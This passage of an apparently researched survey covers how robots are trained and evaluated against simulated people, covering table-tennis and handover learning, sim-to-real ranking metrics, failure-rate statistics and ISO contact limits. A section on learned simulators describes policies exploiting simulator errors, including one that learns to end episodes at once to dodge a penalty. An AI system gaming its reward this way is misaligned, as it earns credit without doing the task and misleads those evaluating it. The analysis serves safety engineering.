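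With ranges, a shot that a player hits once in a hundred times gets as much practice as an ordinary one. The ranges also mostly grow, because the researchers keep the old recordings. If they refitted the model only to the latest shots, difficult balls would gradually disappear from training as players learned to hit easy ones to a clumsy robot. But the researchers discard outliers before fitting the ranges, and a safety test would need to include them, just as it would need the games excluded in Overcooked.

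### Longer rallies, with one exception

Five non-professional players each trained their own policy. Four were co-authors of the paper, because training and testing took about 20 hours per person. For comparison, each player also trained a policy with only the first human model and then gave it the same amount of practice on the real robot.

With the policies from the repeated rounds, rallies averaged 22 hits, counting both sides, and the longest had 150. The average is probably a little high, because the researchers seem to have reported only the 50 longest of 60 rallies. They did this for every policy, though, and the players didn't know which policy they were facing.

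| Players | Rally length with repeated rounds, compared with one round |
|---|---|
| Two beginners | About 70% longer |
| Two intermediate players | About 175% longer |
| One advanced player | Much shorter |
| All five | About 9% longer, not statistically significant |

Without the advanced player, the improvement is large and statistically significant, but the researchers left this player out only after seeing the results. They suspect that this policy had learned to return the ball fast and with topspin. The player then hit it back with topspin and even faster, a kind of shot the robot had never practised against in simulation. They couldn't confirm this explanation because repeating the experiment would have taken too long.

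The better human model seems to account for most of the benefit. When the researchers trained a policy in simulation with the third-round model from the start, it needed only 35% of the real practice to achieve similar rallies with beginners and intermediate players. The rounds may even be unnecessary if someone can guess the right ranges. In a test with one player and no real practice, a hand-designed model of medium width worked about as well as the refitted one. A much wider model, with balls flying at up to 35 m/s, made rallies about 40% shorter.

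Two of the other players also tested each policy. Policies from the repeated rounds kept about 70% of their performance with these unseen partners, compared with about 30% for policies from a single round. This held for the advanced player's policy too. But these partners had all spent hours training a policy on the same robot, so we can't tell from this result how the robot would do with somebody who had never played with it.

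### Table tennis since 2025

Newer table tennis robots are more athletic, but several of the studies focus on the ball and the robot's body and pay little attention to the person. *PACE* (2025) trained a humanoid in simulation and tested it with a ball machine. It hit 29 of 31 balls and returned 19 of them properly. People play differently once the robot returns the ball, which is the difficulty the repeated rounds address. This test leaves that difficulty out because the machine's serves stayed within the range used in training.

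*Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (2026) uses real recordings to improve the prediction of the ball's flight. When the researchers replayed recorded balls to the same policy, it hit and returned more of them with a predictor trained on real data than with a physics-based one. The returns were also faster and had more spin, which makes them harder for a human opponent. That could be a drawback in cooperative play, as the advanced player's rallies suggest.

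A humanoid in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) played 20 rallies of ordinary tennis with a person. Its shots landed so far from their targets that the researchers counted any ball inside the opponent's court as a success. The paper attributes the inaccuracy to the sim-to-real gap. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) covers competitive table tennis for humanoids and cites a paper in Nature by Dürr and colleagues about a robot that outplayed elite players. Learning to win by being hard to predict is quite different from learning to work alongside people.

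### A giver who cannot react

In table tennis, the robot and the person stay at opposite ends of a table, but when a robot takes an object from a person's hand, its gripper has to close a few centimetres from their fingers.

*HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) built a simulator for this task from 1,000 recordings. Ten people picked up 20 objects five times each and offered them across a table to an imagined partner. Like the players who hit balls to an idle robot, these people were not reacting to a robot's movements.

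In the simulator, a virtual hand and the object follow their recorded paths for just under three seconds, then stay in their final positions. The hand doesn't physically hold the object. The simulator releases the object when both gripper fingers have touched it for 0.1 seconds, or when another part of the robot has pushed against it for that long.

The frozen hand makes the task harder in some ways, because a real person can turn a mug so that the robot can reach the handle, or pull their fingers away from the gripper. It also makes the task easier, because a real person can change their mind, hold on for too long or let go too early, and the robot gets no practice with any of this. Chao and colleagues call the assumption "rather naive", but they think it suits people who are busy with something else and hand over objects without looking.

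If any part of the robot touches any part of the hand, the simulator ends the attempt and counts it as a contact failure. The contact rate is the share of attempts that end this way.

In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, Christen, Hilliges and colleagues (2023) trained a robot with these recordings. At first the robot waited until the hand had stopped, and it learned partly from movements generated by a planning program. The researchers then let the robot and the hand move at the same time, using a frozen copy of the first policy as a guide. The reward was 1 for a completed handover and 0 otherwise, so touching the hand was penalized no more than dropping the object.

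The table shows results from 144 recorded handovers kept for testing. The policy trained with generated hands comes from a later study.

| Robot | Success, robot waits | Contact, robot waits | Success, both move | Contact, both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning program that ignores the hand | 62.5% | 27.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GA-DDPG, trained to grasp objects without people | 50.0% | 4.9% | 36.8% | 9.0% |
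| Trained with recorded hands | 75.2% | 9.3% | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Trained with generated hands | 71.5% | 7.9% | 70.6% | 7.2% |

Chao and colleagues explain that GA-DDPG's attempts to grasp the object often failed before its gripper got close to the hand, so its contact rate of 4.9% does not mean that it was careful. The policy trained with recorded hands got close far more often, and it relied on seeing the fingers. When Christen and colleagues trained a version that saw only the object, the contact rate rose from 9.3% to 24.1%.

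The policy also worked with recordings of unfamiliar people. In a separate experiment, it trained with seven of the ten people and was tested on two others. It succeeded in 73.3% of attempts when both the robot and the person moved, with a contact rate of 5.6%.

### Handovers with real people

Christen and colleagues then compared their policy with GA-DDPG on a real robot. Two people each offered ten objects in six fixed ways. The new policy succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts with each person, while GA-DDPG succeeded in 21 with one and 33 with the other. The new policy succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts when people held the object in a common way, but only 15 of 40 when they held it horizontally.

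The researchers counted an attempt as failed if the robot pinched the person's hand or was about to, even if the person pulled away in time. This is a good way to stop attentive participants from hiding a robot's faults, as they probably did in Habitat 3.0.

Six other people could offer the objects however they liked. Success rose to 88.9% for the new policy and 80.0% for GA-DDPG, partly because people often adjusted the object at the last moment. Yet they felt less safe with the new policy. Their average agreement with "I felt safe while the robot was moving" was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 for GA-DDPG. They also thought the new policy was more likely to pinch them (2.7 compared with 2.0).

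Six people are too few to settle the matter, but their comments suggest a reason. GA-DDPG tended to grasp the part of the object closest to the robot, which kept the gripper away from the fingers. The new policy aimed for a firmer grip, and some participants thought it came too close or pushed too much. However, GA-DDPG collided with the hand more often in the tests with fixed poses, so it was not necessarily safer, even though it felt safer.

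### Generating the human side

Recording people with motion capture is expensive, and a robot trained on 20 objects may fail with others. In *SynH2R*, Christen, Feng and colleagues (2023) generated the hand movements instead. A program searches for a stable grip that leaves part of the object free. A simulated hand trained by reinforcement learning then picks up the object and carries it to a random place within the robot's reach. This produced 2,230 handovers of 1,175 objects for training and 4,436 handovers of 1,174 different objects for testing.

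The generated hands are only replayed, so they don't react to the robot either, but they gave it more varied practice. With the new objects, and with the robot and the hand both moving, the policy trained with generated hands succeeded in 55.9% of attempts and touched the hand in 7.5%, compared with 43.2% and 10.9% for the policy trained with recorded hands.

These simulated givers also accommodate the robot, much as simulated pedestrians do by stepping aside. The program points each grip towards the robot so that the far side of the object stays free. The robot has more difficulty taking a small object from someone who wraps their whole hand around it, and Christen and colleagues had already found that their earlier policy failed with some small objects for this reason.

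Eight people compared the two policies on a real robot. After learning which was which, each person handed over ten objects and guessed each time which policy was in control. The group guessed correctly 60 times out of 80, when chance would give about 40, and three participants were right all ten times. Some noticed that the policy trained with recordings tilted the gripper slightly to the left. These results contradict the conclusion of Christen (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers*, that users cannot tell the policies apart.

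A policy can be recognisable without being worse, and both policies completed more than 85% of their handovers. The study therefore supports the more modest claim that generated hands can replace recorded ones in training without an obvious loss.

*Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) also trains a handover policy on simulated images. At each step, the policy predicts how to move the gripper and whether to grasp. In simulated tests with familiar and unfamiliar objects, the robot kept its distance from the hand while approaching. The 2023 study with recorded hands only suggested, as future work, training the giver and the robot together so that the giver learns to respond. As in self-play, the two could then develop habits that real people don't share.

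| | Table tennis (*i-Sim2Real*) | Handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of human data | Each player's own shots, at first without the robot and then with it | Ten people offering objects to an imagined partner; later, generated hands |
| Does the simulated person react? | No, but the refitted ranges reflect how people respond to the robot | No |
| Updated after use with real people | The human model and the policy | Nothing |
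| Real people in the tests | Five players, four of them co-authors | Two and six people with the first policy, eight with the later one |

Handover research has in effect done only the first round of the table tennis method. Nothing participants did with the real robot, such as turning an object or pulling a hand away, was used to update the simulated giver.

### Learning from a real partner

Another way to avoid the circular problem is to train without a simulated person. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions*, Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal (2019) had a robot learn from scratch with a real partner in about 30 minutes.

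An industrial arm held a tray with a ball, some obstacles and a target. The robot's policy tilted the tray along one axis and the person tilted it along the other, so neither could get the ball to the target alone. The robot lost 1 point for every 0.2-second step and gained 10 for reaching the target. Ten people each trained with the robot for 3,000 steps, or ten minutes of movement.

Each person then did ten trials with the robot and ten with a human expert in its place. Five did about equally well with both partners, and the other five did worse with the robot. Those who did well with the robot had reached the target more than twice in the first 500 steps, so early luck probably mattered. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to the robot, because the people were learning too.

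This task posed little risk to the participants because they never touched the robot's tray. They tilted a small tray of their own, and a motion-capture system relayed the movement to the robot. The arm could only rotate its tray, and only within fixed limits, so even the random commands at the start of training could do little more than send the ball the wrong way.

The task was also simple enough to learn quickly, since the policy received six numbers and controlled one. In table tennis, by contrast, the first round of simulated training took at least 90 million balls, going by the settings Abeyruwan and colleagues list. A person hitting a ball every five seconds without a break would need more than 14 years to hit that many. The real player joined only once the robot could already play, and stood at the other end of the table.

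Learning directly from people therefore suits tasks in which the robot's worst possible command is harmless and a few thousand attempts are enough, such as moving a cursor or tilting a tray at a distance. It would not suit handovers, even with a policy that has already trained in simulation. If the robot touched the hand in 9% of attempts, as it did in simulation, it would make about 270 contacts in 3,000 practice handovers. Many would be harmless and people would avoid others, but the robot's exploratory movements could also make contact more frequent.

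The table tennis results suggest a safer way to train robots for handovers. Since most of the benefit seems to have come from the better human model, engineers could record people handing objects to a slow robot whose policy stays fixed, refit the simulated giver to those recordings, and keep the trial and error in simulation. The handover studies have not tested this.

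## Simulated scores compared with real robots

Keeping trial and error in simulation makes sense only if simulated results predict real ones. Researchers check this by running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot, then comparing success rates. The comparisons with real people in Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR covered only two robots each, too few to test a ranking. Other researchers have compared more policies, but with robots that work alone.

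### Two measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the simulated and real success rates of several policies follow a straight line. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. It does not depend on the level of the scores, so r would still be 1 if every policy did half as well in simulation as in reality.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises wrong orderings, alongside the correlation.

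1. For every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, take the difference between their real success rates.
2. For each policy, keep the largest of these differences, or 0 if there are none.
3. Average the results over all policies.

Swapping two policies that are almost equally good therefore raises the MMRV only slightly, while swapping the best and the worst raises it a lot. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator correctly ordered every pair of policies that differ in real performance.

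Suppose engineers test three policies on a real robot and in two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Policy B | 60% | 20% | 85% |
| Policy C | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Correlation with the real rates | | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.133 |

To get the correlation for simulator Y, we first subtract each set's average from its rates. The real rates average 50%, which leaves 30, 10 and −40. Y's rates average 60%, which leaves 15, 25 and −40. We multiply these in pairs and add the products to get 450 + 250 + 1,600 = 2,300. The squares of the differences add up to 2,600 for the real rates and 2,450 for Y's. Dividing 2,300 by √(2,600 × 2,450) ≈ 2,524 gives a correlation of 0.91.

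Y ranks B above A, although A is 20 percentage points better on the real robot. A and B each get a violation of 0.20 and C gets 0, so the MMRV is 0.40 / 3 = 0.133. An engineer who relied on Y would pick the wrong policy despite the high correlation. X ranks the policies correctly, but its rates are further from the real ones.

### The same policies on a simulated and a real table

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a table with an SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The arm has to put household objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction.

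Hickok compared five policies, none of which had trained on data from the real set-up. Four are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learned by imitating demonstrations by people steering the simulated arm. The fifth is an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to move the arm and uses one of the other policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each policy attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulator and on the real table.

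| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the MMRV is 0, and the correlation is 0.90. A random guess would probably not put all five in the right order. But the last three had 11, 8 and 7 real successes, so different outcomes in a few trials could have changed their order. The 95% confidence interval for the MMRV extends to 0.169, which is worse than simulator Y's MMRV in the example.

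Success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high in simulation. Of the 225 pairs of attempts, 67 had different outcomes, and in 57 of those the policy succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. This was partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and an attempt failed if the bin moved by more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulator to 70–90% of their real size, which presumably made them easier to grip.

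The clock stopped while the language model computed, both in the simulator and on the real table. The agent took a median of 197 seconds per attempt, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. Objects on a table stay in place while the model computes, but a person would move, as PARTNR's slower planner showed.

Safety engineers also need to know how a robot fails. In a separate experiment, Hickok trained one policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested the first in reality and the second in simulation on 906 matched tasks. The overall pattern of failures was similar. With familiar objects, most failures in the three placement and movement tasks were imprecise placements (69% in reality, 62% in simulation). With unfamiliar kinds of object, most involved a bad grasp or the wrong object (74% in reality, 93% in simulation). But when both policies failed at the same task,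 they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. The simulator does not account for all of this mismatch, because the positions of the objects and the amount of training data also differed.

### When the real robot does better

Ranawaka and colleagues built SimFoundry, which creates a simulated scene from a single video of a real one. They tested up to five policies on each of seven tasks, and on some tasks the simulated scores were far lower than the real ones.

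| Task | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishware (three policies) | 100%, 100%, 40% | 34%, 64%, 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Throwing away trash (three policies) | 20%, 48%, 0% | 0%, 4%, 0% | 0.910 | 0.067 |
| Putting a marker in a cup (five policies) | 40%, 92%, 28%, 88%, 88% | 40%, 88%, 28%, 88%, 80% | 0.995 | 0.008 |

On the dishware task, the simulator gave different scores to two policies that performed equally well in reality. This does not count as a rank violation because their real success rates are equal. On the trash task, the simulator gave 0% both to a policy that succeeded in 20% of real trials and to one that never succeeded. The missed difference counts against the worse policy, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067. Across all seven tasks, the correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV averaged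 0.018.

Whether simulation overstates or understates a policy's real success probably depends on where the policy trained. Hickok's policies trained in simulation and did better there, while the dishware-stacking policies tested by Ranawaka and colleagues trained on real demonstrations and did better in reality. Hickok advises treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success, but this would be wrong for the dishware policies.

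Policies trained in simulation can score higher or lower on real robots than they do in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues trained policies for a two-armed robot entirely in SimFoundry. One policy threw away the trash in 97% of simulated trials and in none of the real ones, while another put a pot on a stove in 85% of simulated trials and 91% of real ones.

Simulated scores can match real ones well in one study and poorly in another. Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in an earlier simulator, PolaRiS, and found much weaker correlations. When the task was to put a cup in a bowl, the policy that did worst on the real robot scored highest in PolaRiS. However, PolaRiS is meant for policies that have had a little extra training on its images, and these had not. Hickok also cites a retest of SIMPLER, the simulator for which MMRV was introduced, in which the simulated scores agreed only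 weakly with new trials on real robots.

When the task is simple, success rates in simulation can even match those on real robots. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026), a policy for picking up objects succeeded in 79.9% of simulated trials and in 70% to 83% of trials on four real robots. A rival policy succeeded in 20.9% of simulated trials and 25.0% of real ones. The simulated and real objects were different, so some of this agreement may be luck.

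The robots in these three studies handle objects, doors and drawers. None of the tasks includes a person, who might step aside, flinch or change their mind.

### Ranking policies and certifying one

A simulator that ranks policies in the right order is good enough for choosing between them, but it can still be useless for certification. To certify a policy, an engineer has to show that it injures people less often than some limit allows, which requires the actual injury rate.

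Suppose a simulator shows a fifth of every policy's real collision rate. Three policies that hit people in 1%, 2% and 4% of real encounters would score 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0, the best possible values. But if the limit is 0.5%, the first two policies would pass in simulation even though their real collision rates are above it.

The published comparisons give no fixed factor that engineers could use to convert simulated scores into real ones. In Hickok's study, real success was between 36% and 80% of simulated success, depending on the policy, and in the dishware task it was higher than simulated success.

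Simulated people add another difficulty, because errors in how they behave can change the ranking of policies as well as their scores. A bin with the wrong mass makes the task harder or easier for every policy that uses it, so the ranking has a good chance of staying the same. But pedestrians who always yield mainly help the policies that fail to give way, and those policies can then rank too high.

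### A learned simulator that had never seen a fall

A simulator can be a neural network. One example, the Robotic World Model, uses the recent movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the commands to its joints to predict how it will move next. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a policy can be trained entirely on predicted motion. Singh (2026) rebuilt this simulator in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* and checked whether policies trained in it could walk.

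The public data consist of 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never falls. Singh trained simulators on most of this recording and then trained policies in three of them, one in each. He tested each policy for 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulation of the robot, and the simulated robot fell in every episode.

The learned simulators predicted almost none of the falls in the physics episodes, with at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ending in a fall. The imagined scores were also misleading about which policy was best. The three policies that always fell in the physics episodes had imagined scores of 3.79 to 5.13, while a policy trained in the original developers' version of the simulator scored 2.07 and fell in only 10% of physics episodes.

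The audit used no real robot, and Singh built its physics simulation by hand. Errors in the simulation are unlikely to explain the falls, because the developers' finished policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the same simulation. But the audit covers only one robot and one gait, and nobody has reproduced it independently.

Singh trained 18 copies of the developers' simulator further on data from the physics simulation. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. A better way to tell which copies would produce walking policies was to take a policy that could already walk, run it in each copy, and measure how well it followed its commands. This test may only measure how far a copy had drifted from the original simulator, and it requires already having a trusted policy.

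Engineers could try something similar with simulated people. They could take a robot with a known collision rate among real people, run it among simulated ones, and compare the two rates.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a simulator for a robot that can walk in three ways might be built from recordings of only one.

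| Gait | In the recordings? | Score in the learned simulator | Score in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trot | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Leaning far forward | No | 7 | 1 |
| High steps | No | 0 | 6 |

The simulator scores the trot correctly, so a check against the recordings finds no error. It overestimates leaning forward by 6 points and underestimates the third gait by 6, so its average error over the three gaits is zero. But training selects the gait with the highest simulated score, which is leaning forward, the worst of the three in reality. The robot also misses a good gait because the simulator underestimates it.

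This fits what Singh found. In simulation, the three failed policies moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy did. The simulator had little basis for its predictions that far from the data, and it had no examples of falls to learn from.

One remedy is to train several predictors and deduct reward when their predictions differ, since a difference suggests that the situation is unlike their training data. But a policy can exploit this penalty too. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty was larger than any reward the robot could get by walking, so the policy learned to end the episode immediately. Imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1.

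If simulated pedestrians always yield, a robot can learn to push through crowds, which likewise exploits an error in the human model. The longer a policy trains with the same simulated people, the more chances it has to learn to exploit such errors.

The good rankings in the tabletop studies may therefore not extend to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Hickok's four neural networks imitated demonstrations, and the policies that Ranawaka and colleagues ranked were not trained in SimFoundry. None of them had learned by trial and error in the simulator, which can produce behaviour that scores well only there.

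### Simulators that generate video

Some learned simulators take an image of a scene and the robot's commands and generate video of what the robot's cameras would probably record next. Engineers can add a person's hand to the scene by editing the image, without building a simulated body or putting anyone at risk.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a version of the video generator Veo to look for unsafe behaviour in robot policies. The team added hazards to images of scenes, had another AI model filter the edited images, and generated video of what a policy would do. It left out obviously unsafe instructions, because a separate filter can reject those without running the policy. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper moved towards the block and touched a human hand.

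To check these predictions, the team recreated the scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on a real robot. This is good evidence that the dangers were not just artefacts of the video. The team acknowledges that props are not fully representative. A prop hand, for example, would not pull away or reach for the same block.

Repeating scenes that look dangerous in the video can only expose false alarms. To find dangers that the simulator misses, engineers would also have to repeat scenes that look safe. *World Models Dream of Success* (Hickok, Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that publicly released simulators of this kind often predict success for attempts that really failed. A simulator with this bias could show the gripper closing neatly on the block when it would really have closed on a finger. Even a correct video shows only that the gripper touches the hand, not how hard.

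### How many trials without a failure

A perfect record in a small test is weak evidence of safety. If a robot fails each trial independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A policy that completed all 45 of Hickok's arrangements could still fail in about one attempt in 15. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the robot fails once in n encounters, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so engineers need about 47,000 encounters.

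Running 30,000 one-minute encounters with real people would take 500 hours and expose the participants to risk. A simulator as fast as the one Wang and colleagues used for pedestrians could run them in about five hours.

The trials must also differ. Running the same encounter 30,000 times, with the same movements and no randomness, amounts to one trial. This mistake is easy to make with recorded data. Singh reports that he once treated 3,200 overlapping stretches of a recording as independent, when they came from only four separate stretches.

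### Behaviours that the simulated people lack

The 3/n limit applies only to encounters like those in the test. Let m be the share of real encounters in which people do something that the simulated people never do. The real failure rate is then

p = (1 − m)·p₁ + m·p₂

where p₁ is the robot's failure rate in the encounters that the simulation covers and p₂ is its failure rate in the others. Simulated trials provide information about p₁ only, and even that assumes that the simulation is accurate for the encounters it covers.

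If the missing behaviours make up 2% of real encounters and the robot fails in half of those, they contribute 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the real failure rate.

| Simulated trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate in simulation | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | At least 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | At least 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | At least 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | At least 1% |

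Running more simulated trials lowers the upper limit on the failure rate but does not change how often the real robot fails. After 30,000 trials, the real failure rate is at least 100 times the limit.

If a robot fails in 1% of encounters, a test with about 300 real encounters has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This assumes that participants behave as people would in ordinary use. If they are unusually attentive, as they probably were in Habitat 3.0, the real test may also lack the behaviours that the simulation left out.

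Engineers could also try to measure m directly by comparing real encounters with what the simulated people can do. If they know nothing about p₂, they have to allow for the robot failing every time. To bound the contribution of missing behaviours at 1 in 10,000, they would then need to observe about 30,000 independent real encounters without finding any behaviour that the simulation lacks.

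## Contact limits in robot safety standards

Because nobody can fully predict how people will behave, safety standards limit how close a robot can come to a person while moving, or how hard it can hit them, rather than relying on estimates of how often it will hit someone. These limits apply whatever the robot learned in training.

### Which standard covers which robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate documents for different kinds of robot.

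| Document | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Current editions date from 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots that share a space with workers | Published in 2016; now largely absorbed into ISO 10218 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Current edition dates from 2014; a replacement was awaiting approval in June 2026 |
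| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. ISO 10218-2 now includes its content, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software. ANSI still sells the specification with the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 in its *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package*.

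Many robots that work near people fall outside the industrial standard, ISO 10218-2. It excludes household robots, healthcare, the lifting of people and any place open to the public (ISO, 2025). A robot that tidies a home would come under ISO 13482 instead. ISO does not intend that standard for medical applications, so it may not cover every robot that washes or feeds patients. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition of ISO 13482 for approval in July 2025.

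Humanoids pose a further problem because they need power to stay upright. If someone cuts the power, a humanoid falls over, whereas an arm bolted to a table stays in place because its brakes hold it. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which BSI, the British standards body, put online, no ISO standard covered industrial robots of this kind. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so the finished standard would not cover a humanoid falling at a show. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that such gaps are common and that standards lag behind the technology.

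### Stopping before contact

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, describes four ways for people and robots to share a space. A robot can stand still while someone is in its workspace, or move only when a person guides it by hand. It can also move by itself near people if it stops before reaching them (speed and separation monitoring) or cannot hit them too hard (power and force limiting).

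With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot has to stop before they touch. The minimum distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them.
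- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds. If the sensors can't measure the person's speed, engineers usually assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The allowances in the last two rows of the table are invented.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
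|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Person reaches in undetected | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | Assumed | 0.06 m |
| Minimum distance | | 1.15 m |

This protection also relies on a human model, a person who walks straight at the robot and never steps aside. The model is deliberately pessimistic, and it can't hide a robot's faults the way simulated pedestrians who give way can. The assumption can still be too mild, because someone running at 2.5 m/s, the top speed of the simulated person in Habitat 3.0, would need another 0.36 m of separation.

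Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, the sensors only have to detect that something is there, not what it is or where it is going.

The drawback is the space the robot needs. In a crowd, a robot that stopped whenever someone came within 1.15 m would spend much of its time standing still. Care robots can't maintain a distance from people at all, so they need a limit on force instead.

### Limiting the force of contact

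ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes brief impacts, in which the body can recoil, from contact that clamps a body part against something. For a brief impact, a simple model treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. The formula follows from two expressions for energy:

1. The energy of the approach is ½μv², where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person and μ is their combined effective mass.
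2. A spring of stiffness k that is compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).
3. If all the energy of the approach goes into the spring, the two are equal, and the highest permissible speed is v = F/√(μk).

The combined effective mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R, where m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R is that of the robot. The robot's effective mass is less than its total mass because its base doesn't move. A common estimate is half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the robot is carrying.

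The usual inputs for the chest are a limit of 280 N for a brief impact, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective body mass of 40 kg. With a robot of 10 kg,

μ = (40 × 10)/(40 + 10) = 8 kg

v = 280/√(8 × 25,000) ≈ 280/447 ≈ 0.63 m/s

At that speed, well below walking pace, the impact would compress the chest by about 11 mm. If the robot had an effective mass of 30 kg instead, the limit would drop to 0.43 m/s. Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot had too little time to get out of somebody's way even at 0.5 m/s, so a speed limit that makes collisions milder can also make them more likely.

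The formula also uses relative speed, so the person's own movement counts. Someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1 m/s exceeds the 0.63 m/s limit, and slowing the robot can't prevent that.

The same force hurts more on a smaller area, so force alone is not enough to judge a contact. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, assessors use force limits for blunt surfaces and pressure limits for fairly sharp ones. A 100 N push spread over 20 cm² produces a pressure of 5 N/cm², but the same push from a 1 cm² corner produces 100 N/cm².

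The limits are also uncertain. DGUV reports that those in ISO/TS 15066 came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments with people. To provide better ones, researchers applied impacts and pinching loads to more than 100 people, using a pendulum and an algometer, a device that presses on the body to measure sensitivity to pain. The research institute Fraunhofer IFF then used the data to calculate new limits for all 29 body parts in the specification. Even well-tested limits for workers might not protect a child or a frail patient.

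### Why engineers measure the contact

Engineers normally check contact limits by having the robot hit a measuring instrument. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object (peak pressure)*, a protocol from the European robot-safety project COVR, describes how to check whether an impact's force and pressure stay within the limits for the human body.

The instrument must be about as soft as the body part it represents. In the chest example, an instrument three times as stiff as the chest would show 485 N instead of 280 N. IFA, DGUV's institute for occupational safety, therefore provides a table for converting readings from devices of different stiffness.

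A measurement reflects the robot's actual mass, delays and brake condition, even if no one has modelled them. A simulator would need correct values for all three, and modest errors matter. The table shows how some errors would affect the two earlier examples.

| Part of the simulation | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue | The real body part is twice as stiff | The force is 396 N instead of 280 N |
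| Masses | The simulated robot has an effective mass of 5 kg instead of 10 kg | The calculation permits 0.84 m/s, at which the real force is 376 N |
| Sensor delay | The robot pushes at 0.63 m/s for another 0.01 seconds against a chest pinned to a wall | The force rises by almost 160 N |
| Worn parts | Braking takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3 | The robot needs another 0.21 m of separation |

Many simulators represent people as discs or cylinders, which can't supply this information. People in headsets can't supply it either, because they feel no contact. The bathing simulator by He and colleagues comes closer, but only because they first measured real contact with a manikin.

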